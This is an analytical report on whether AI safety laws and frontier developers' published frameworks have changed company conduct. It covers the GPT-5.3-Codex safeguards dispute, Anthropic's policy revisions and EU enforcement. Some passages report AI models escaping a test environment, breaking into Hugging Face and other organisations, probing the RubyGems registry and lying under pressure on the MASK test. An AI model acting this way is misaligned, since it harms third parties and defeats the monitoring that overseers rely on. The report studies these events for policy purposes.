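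Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none described a way to look for unknown risks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the low scores are partly due to companies not doing things that other AI companies already do.

The scores still provide little evidence about compliance. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark more demanding than current practice and did not match it to SB 53 or the Code of Practice. They scored only what the frameworks contain, so a careless company with a long document would outscore a careful one with a short document. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

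The finding that frameworks are vague matters more for enforcement, because nobody can show that a company broke a framework that says it "may" pause development "as appropriate". SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to make fewer specific commitments.

The Future of Life Institute assesses much more than documents, using 37 indicators that include dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower policies, military use and long-term plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. On safety frameworks, the grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

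Several indicators are unrelated to any law, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence or answered the institute's own survey. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, including all three that got an F overall (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), so the grades may partly reflect willingness to cooperate. The institute also advocates for stronger action on AI risk, and the panel included the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

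Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on what the public can find out about their main models, from the data and computing power used to build them to their effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024, partly because of new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

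A developer can score low on that index and still comply fully with the EU's AI Act, because most of the documentation the Act requires doesn't have to be public. A high score doesn't guarantee compliance either. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the Dublin tracker lists four of its Granite models without a training-data summary. xAI scored 14 and has since published at least two summaries.

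### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. The tests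 were hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network.

If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to protect it from theft and guard against misuse by outsiders. For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives the company or works against it while staff are using the model. The Midas Project said these misalignment safeguards appeared to be missing.

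OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary. It interprets its framework as requiring them only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, as reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

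The framework's text gives OpenAI only limited support. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the cybersecurity entry, in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. One can reasonably argue that the safeguard addresses the risk beside it and applies only when that risk is present. But a separate table on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any field, so the extra line under cybersecurity adds very little if OpenAI is right.

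Others read the text as the Midas Project did. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is more useful evidence because it was written before anyone had a stake in the dispute. It said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. That fits the Midas Project's interpretation, though the word "probably" slightly helps OpenAI's case.

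Even if OpenAI is right about the text, its evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it had no robust test for this ability, and it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Working for a long time on an assigned task isn't the same as running an attack without direction, but it gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion.

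OpenAI did have some protection in place. It had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI says in the system card that it would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI thus comes close to conceding the factual half of the accusation, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the framework required more.

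The question came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to count as long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, quoted the Midas Project's founder asking where the misalignment safeguards were now. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, since the models in the breach were newer.

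Several experts thought the July models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this. In August, OpenAI said that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyber capability and that it had paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). It also said that it now monitored all agentic uses of Astra for misalignment, including during training and evaluation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether pausing some work complies with the framework, because that depends on when OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards.

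California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any finding on the February accusation. His office told Nolan at the time that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

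California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). These claims resemble those in the Midas Project's complaint, but the state presents its suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents. No court has yet decided whether the state's claims are true.

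The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but it is less certain that OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court might well accept a company's plausible reading of its own badly written document.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty threshold

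On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked where those evaluations were.

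A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model and that the model's evaluations still applied. Google later added that it had carried out additional safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model and that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

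That conclusion is plausible but unproven, because extra inference compute alone could explain the higher score. However, Google's first answer doesn't address the criticism, because its framework refers to an increase in performance, not just a new model. The second answer would settle the matter if outsiders could see the evaluations. If Google did run them before launch, it kept its promise to test and can be criticised mainly for publishing late.

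In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A limit with an unwritten exception for coding models is also not much of a limit. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent, just under the threshold. That could reflect a real improvement or training aimed at the test, and one score can't distinguish them.

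xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 four months before SB 53 took effect, so the release could not have broken that law. The EU's duties for developers already applied, and xAI had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission could not yet issue fines.

OpenAI, Google and xAI all defended themselves by saying that the relevant commitment didn't cover the model in question. A regulator enforcing frameworks will therefore need a way to settle what the frameworks cover, preferably before a model is released. The accounts of the Google and xAI cases come from the group that made the accusations. That group looks for violations, so its cases don't show how often companies keep their commitments.

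### What can outsiders not see?

Most of the evidence about compliance in the EU goes to the AI Office in confidence. The Office sent its first formal information requests in August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even when a training-data summary is public, outsiders can check whether it is complete and consistent but not whether it is true, because they have no access to the data.

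Developers' internal use of models is even harder to observe. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but these summaries don't have to be public. In the Hugging Face case, the harm reached another company and OpenAI disclosed it. If the models had misbehaved only within OpenAI's systems, the public might never have known.

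SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. Withholding details can be sensible. For example, the safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card summarizes an internal report that contained details useful to attackers. But readers can't tell whether such an omission might also hide a weak test.

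Perhaps most importantly, outsiders can't check a developer's judgment about what its model can do. That judgment determines which safeguards apply, so it can be expensive for the developer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Outsiders would need the test results, and probably the internal arguments about them, to form their own view.

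Independent auditors could get that access, but the audits Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. Gallagher points out that these audits will also be limited, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can confirm that the company followed it, but not that the framework is adequate.

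## Have the rules changed what developers do?

The laws have produced new documents and reporting channels, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed how developers test their models or decide when to release them. Any effect is hard to isolate because the leading companies had already promised most of what SB 53 and the Code of Practice now require, and had done some of it.

### What companies had already promised

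In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including adversarial testing, reporting their models' limitations and protecting model weights (the parameters of a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

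These scores are based on public evidence, so they can miss things that companies did. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. A high score doesn't show that the pledge had any effect either, since some indicators, such as advancing AI safety research, cover things that several of the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended follow-up reports from companies partly for this reason.

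The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were closer to what the laws now require. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. After the deadline, the Midas Project judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). xAI had published a draft that Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders.

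All twelve companies that have published a safety framework did so before they were legally required to. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, already included all twelve before OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025. That was months before the EU published the Code of Practice and California passed SB 53. The count was still twelve in September 2026, so the laws don't seem to have led any developer to publish its first framework, though Mistral may have submitted one in confidence.

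Some voluntary frameworks had also changed what developers did. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky has an interest in that conclusion, but he also reports less flattering results, such as confusion within the company about what its security standard required. Anthropic switched on these safeguards in May 2025, so they can't be a result of SB 53.

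Legislators chose this overlap with existing practice. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and CSIS found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. A law written this way should cause little visible change at the leading companies, and its effect, if any, would be to stop them from weakening their existing practices.

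### What changed around the deadlines

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed before-and-after evidence. It traces individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks, six published before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and six afterwards. Zhu counted changes to, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, or how firmly it bound the company, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, identified each change.

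| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Weakened, as a share of weakened and strengthened | 78% | 72% |
| The same share without Anthropic | 75% | 60% |
| Changes the company did not clearly announce (excluding xAI, which published no accounts) | 60% | 67% |

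Additions rose from 26 percent of all changes to 43 percent. SB 53 could have caused the increase, but Meta alone made 57 of the 121 additions in 2026. Without Meta, the later share is 32 percent. Meta's revision roughly doubled the number of commitments in its framework. SB 53 could plausibly have caused that revision, but Meta could equally have been catching up with its rivals after starting with a thin framework.

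SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their reasons when they materially change a framework, yet the share of changes that companies didn't clearly announce rose slightly. A company can easily satisfy the requirement with a general explanation that leaves out most of the individual changes. Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused any of these shifts, and the coding has weaknesses. A Claude model did the first pass, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Other Claude models largely agreed on the direction of changes but agreed less on whether a company had announced them. Anthropic makes Claude and is also one of the companies whose frameworks the study covers.

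A smaller change is easier to connect to a particular law. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a framework for SB 53 that covered cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By July 2026 Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation. SB 53 gave the company little reason to add it. But the EU's Code requires signatories to assess it, and the Commission was about to gain the power to impose fines.

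SB 53 created the new channels for incident reports, risk assessments and whistleblowers that Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises. Some companies already had internal channels, but employees who complain through those have less protection than employees whom the law shields. The new channels change conduct only if people use them, or if managers behave differently because someone might.

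### Do companies that signed the Code behave differently?

Neither Meta nor xAI is a good comparison group for developers that signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act, and xAI signed the safety chapter, though not the rest.

The available comparisons show no advantage from signing the Code. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral, which signed the whole Code, received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users choose their own safety controls. The institute's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, of which only Meta refused to sign the Code, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause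 development near danger thresholds.

Zhu's figures support the same conclusion. Meta's 2026 revision weakened 11 existing commitments and strengthened 13, while Anthropic's February revision weakened 56 and strengthened 4. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. The Code requires signatories to provide a changelog, which xAI may have sent to the AI Office privately. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for material changes, but it doesn't define "material". If the June revision was material in the legal sense, xAI appears not to have met this requirement.

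Self-selection would make even a clear gap in favour of signatories hard to interpret. A company that already has safety staff and a written framework gets legal certainty from the Code with little extra work. A company without them has to build them first, and one that objects to the approach does not sign. The White House commitments show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories tended to score higher, and that the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Signing in July rather than September 2023 is unlikely to have made these companies safer.

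### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would put corresponding safeguards in place before going further. In May 2025 Anthropic still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

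That commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nevertheless took the commitment to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

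Anthropic supported SB 53 but did not use this policy to comply with it. On December 19, 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that this made Anthropic the first major developer to present a plan for complying with the law. Anthropic said it would use the new document to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law. It says the compliance framework covers how it sorts models into capability tiers, mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

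Gallagher says the compliance framework is significantly thinner than the policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. By this account, regulators can't enforce the detailed policy, only the framework, which leaves nearly everything to the company's discretion. Zhu found that Anthropic had issued four versions of the framework by July 2026 and withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers can't compare the changelog with the earlier texts.

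On February 24, 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no general commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could withstand state-backed thieves, are now industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic covers statutory requirements, including those of SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

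Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgment of what its rivals are doing.

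Version 3.0 also introduced a public roadmap and public Risk Reports. The roadmap sets safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that these reports resemble those that SB 53 requires developers to send confidentially to the state. The law may have made it easier for Anthropic to publish something similar, though the company traces the idea to a safeguards report it wrote in 2025. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it heavily.

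Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the case for asking others to act was weak. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards by itself, in which case pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Karnofsky argues that the old policy created the pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent, because passing a high threshold would have triggered a ruinous pause with little public benefit.

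The critics accept that this pressure was real but draw a different lesson from it. Gallagher concludes that companies shouldn't write the rules by which the public judges them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. Williams and Freund are, on balance, mildly in favour of the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they note that the change didn't lower any existing safeguard. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to campaign harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would let a government agency act on the results of mandatory tests.

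SB 53 probably explains why Anthropic has two documents, but not why it dropped the pause. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started well before Newsom signed the bill. The voluntary policy was also separate from the company's SB 53 framework, so Anthropic did not need to weaken it to avoid a fine.

Using the old policy to comply with SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause either. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, and Anthropic explained this change at length. In December, Anthropic had said that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", and the law can do little more than that. This protection did not cover the voluntary policy, and Zhu found that Anthropic had failed to clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes in version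 3.0.

However, without SB 53 and the EU's rules, Anthropic might now have no framework for radiological and nuclear risks or cyber operations. Its compliance framework covers all of these, but Version 3.0 of its policy no longer covers the first two or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic may, though, have removed them from the policy precisely because the compliance framework covered them.

### Does legal force lead companies to promise less?

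Anthropic's choice fits the suspicion that developers will promise less if a state can fine them for breaking their promises. Gallagher expects other companies to follow Anthropic, and expects the rules they write for themselves to "converge on the weakest rules".

This is hard to reconcile with another of Gallagher's complaints, that a maximum fine of $1 million per violation means little to companies with billions in revenue. If the fine is too small to deter companies from breaking promises, it shouldn't deter them from making promises either. Both claims can be true only if investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity hurt companies much more than the fine does. That is plausible, but then the law also gives companies more reason to keep their promises than the size of the fine suggests.

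In Zhu's counts, companies did not weaken their frameworks faster once SB 53 applied, which is evidence against legal force being the main cause of weaker promises. Excluding Anthropic, whose revised policy isn't its SB 53 document, the share of changes that weakened a framework fell from 75 to 60 percent, though a few large revisions strongly affect both figures.

Companies also weakened their frameworks heavily when nobody could fine them for a breach. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 weakened 47 commitments and strengthened ten, and OpenAI's of April 2025 weakened 30 and strengthened two. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to this when the company released Claude Opus 4 that May. Commercial pressure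 is a simpler explanation for these changes than anticipation of regulation, though the latter may account for some of them. The policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht also cited commercial pressure in July 2024, when they predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Legal force seems to have more influence on which document a promise goes into, and promises don't all move in the same direction. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments from its voluntary policy to a compliance document, where they presumably became easier to enforce. Nobody has shown that other companies are keeping their detailed promises out of regulators' reach, as Gallagher fears.

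The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength because he thinks the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its first policy fixed the share of compute that testers should spend drawing out a model's abilities, but the company dropped the figure a year later because methods for doing this go out of date. Karnofsky also worries that a strong focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. If a statute had fixed either requirement, the company would have had to keep following it.

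But companies have used the same freedom to remove details that weren't out of date. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating" research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that a later version dropped both the multiple and the dates, while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders now have no number to check the company's judgment against. There is a good case for letting companies revise their testing methods, but a much weaker one for letting them revise their thresholds.

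Rules can keep some flexibility without leaving everything to the developers. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal agency supervises the board. No equivalent exists for AI, and creating one would take years. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A company could still drop a promise, but readers wouldn't have to compare versions to find out. This would be a small amendment to SB 53, and it looks like the better place to start.

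### What comparing the texts could settle

Zhu sorted changes by type, not by whether a law required them. A researcher could check each of Meta's 57 new commitments against SB 53. If most matched the statute, and companies outside its scope hadn't added the same items, the law would be the most likely cause. If most covered things that aren't in the law, Meta was probably catching up with its competitors.

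Comparing Anthropic's compliance framework with its voluntary policy would directly test whether companies make weaker promises when those promises are legally binding. The same company wrote both documents, and both cover biological weapons, sabotage and model security. If the framework consistently uses "may" where the policy uses "will", legal caution is the obvious explanation.

Such comparisons depend on old versions remaining available. Besides the three versions that Anthropic withdrew, Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file with changed text under the same label or address, two with material changes. The AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to make these comparisons, because signatories of the Code must send it each update within five business days. It could also compare versions of frameworks that the public never sees.

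## What have regulators done with their powers?

Regulators have mostly requested information. By December 6, 2026, the European Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies, but it had not announced an investigation, a test of a model or a fine. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, although the state had said that the company's best-known incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's and Illinois's laws aren't in force yet and South Korea isn't imposing fines yet, so nearly all the evidence about enforcement of the new safety rules comes from the EU and California.

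### What steps can the Commission take?

| Step | What it involves | Announced use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The developer must supply documents and answers | More than 30 companies since August |
| Model evaluation | Officials or outside experts test the model | None |
| Corrective order | The developer must comply with the Act or reduce a risk | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer must limit the model or take it off the EU market | None |
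| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a developer's answers to information requests aren't enough to judge compliance, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how officials would test a model. They can demand its parameters, its source code and access to the machines it runs on, including everything the company's own employees can reach. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of what they do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass the test.

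The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many testers gained their experience by working for developers, so a strict approach would leave few candidates.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission normally opens a formal proceeding, sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening a proceeding if it has made a preliminary finding of a breach and there is a risk of serious harm. In principle, the Commission could therefore act almost as fast as the US government did against Fable 5 in June.

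Ordinary cases will probably be much slower. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

The unit responsible for the new powers has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced in June. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. A team of 36 could plausibly read the safety frameworks of a dozen companies but could not run its own tests on every major release, so the AI Office will have to choose its cases or rely heavily on what developers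 tell it.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the EU. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

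Reports of how many companies received requests are confusing because the Commission asked about two subjects. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said these requests went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. The Commission asked a smaller, undisclosed number of companies about safety and security. These companies develop the most advanced models, but the Commission left out some such developers because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them. A safety request therefore doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach, and a company that didn't receive one may just have been cooperative.

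The safety questions covered:

- how developers protect their models and hardware, so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. In October Virkkunen identified OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The inclusion of Chinese companies is notable because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot haven't signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office doesn't automatically receive a safety framework from them.

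The document was titled "Simple request for information", but companies have a legal duty to answer it. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

The copyright requests could show whether enforcement changes what companies do, because they went out on a known date and many of the companies that received them had failed to publish their summaries. If those companies published the missing summaries in September and October at a much higher rate than before, the requests would be the likely reason. Nobody has published that comparison. The number of published summaries has risen sharply since January, but the totals don't show how much of the rise came after the requests.

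### How did regulators learn of the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Senior Commission officials responded on July 31 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

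OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face incident. The legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the AI Act required OpenAI to tell the Office, but they warn that the Act may not require companies to report future incidents.

OpenAI didn't formally report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, in May, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside security researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

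A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official incident report. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be, so the lack of a report doesn't prove a breach of the Act. OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the one incident it reported seems to be the worst of those known. If the researchers are right about the attempted exploit, that interpretation is hard to defend, because a regulator would want to know about a failed attempt when a later one could succeed.

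On September 16, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases of misbehaviour by its models. The Commission can claim some influence, because it had publicly warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. But the announcement also came days after the RubyGems revelations and just after the heads of several leading companies had agreed to step up their safety work. Current and former employees had also been raising concerns in public. Because these pressures all fell within the same two weeks, nobody can say how much the AI Act contributed.

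### Why didn't SB 53's reporting rule apply?

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when models from OpenAI, which is based in the state, entered Hugging Face's systems. But the state said the case didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The likely reason is the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer's loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported injuries or losses on that scale at Hugging Face.

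One category doesn't require any harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape from a test environment arguably comes close to this, but it would qualify only with evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than simply got past a barrier, and that the escape indicated a higher catastrophic risk. The state's answer implies that it didn't think the case met those conditions.

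State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Wiener has a stake in that view, but the text of SB 1047 gives it some support. The bill would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that one break-in didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe, so SB 1047 might not have settled the matter either.

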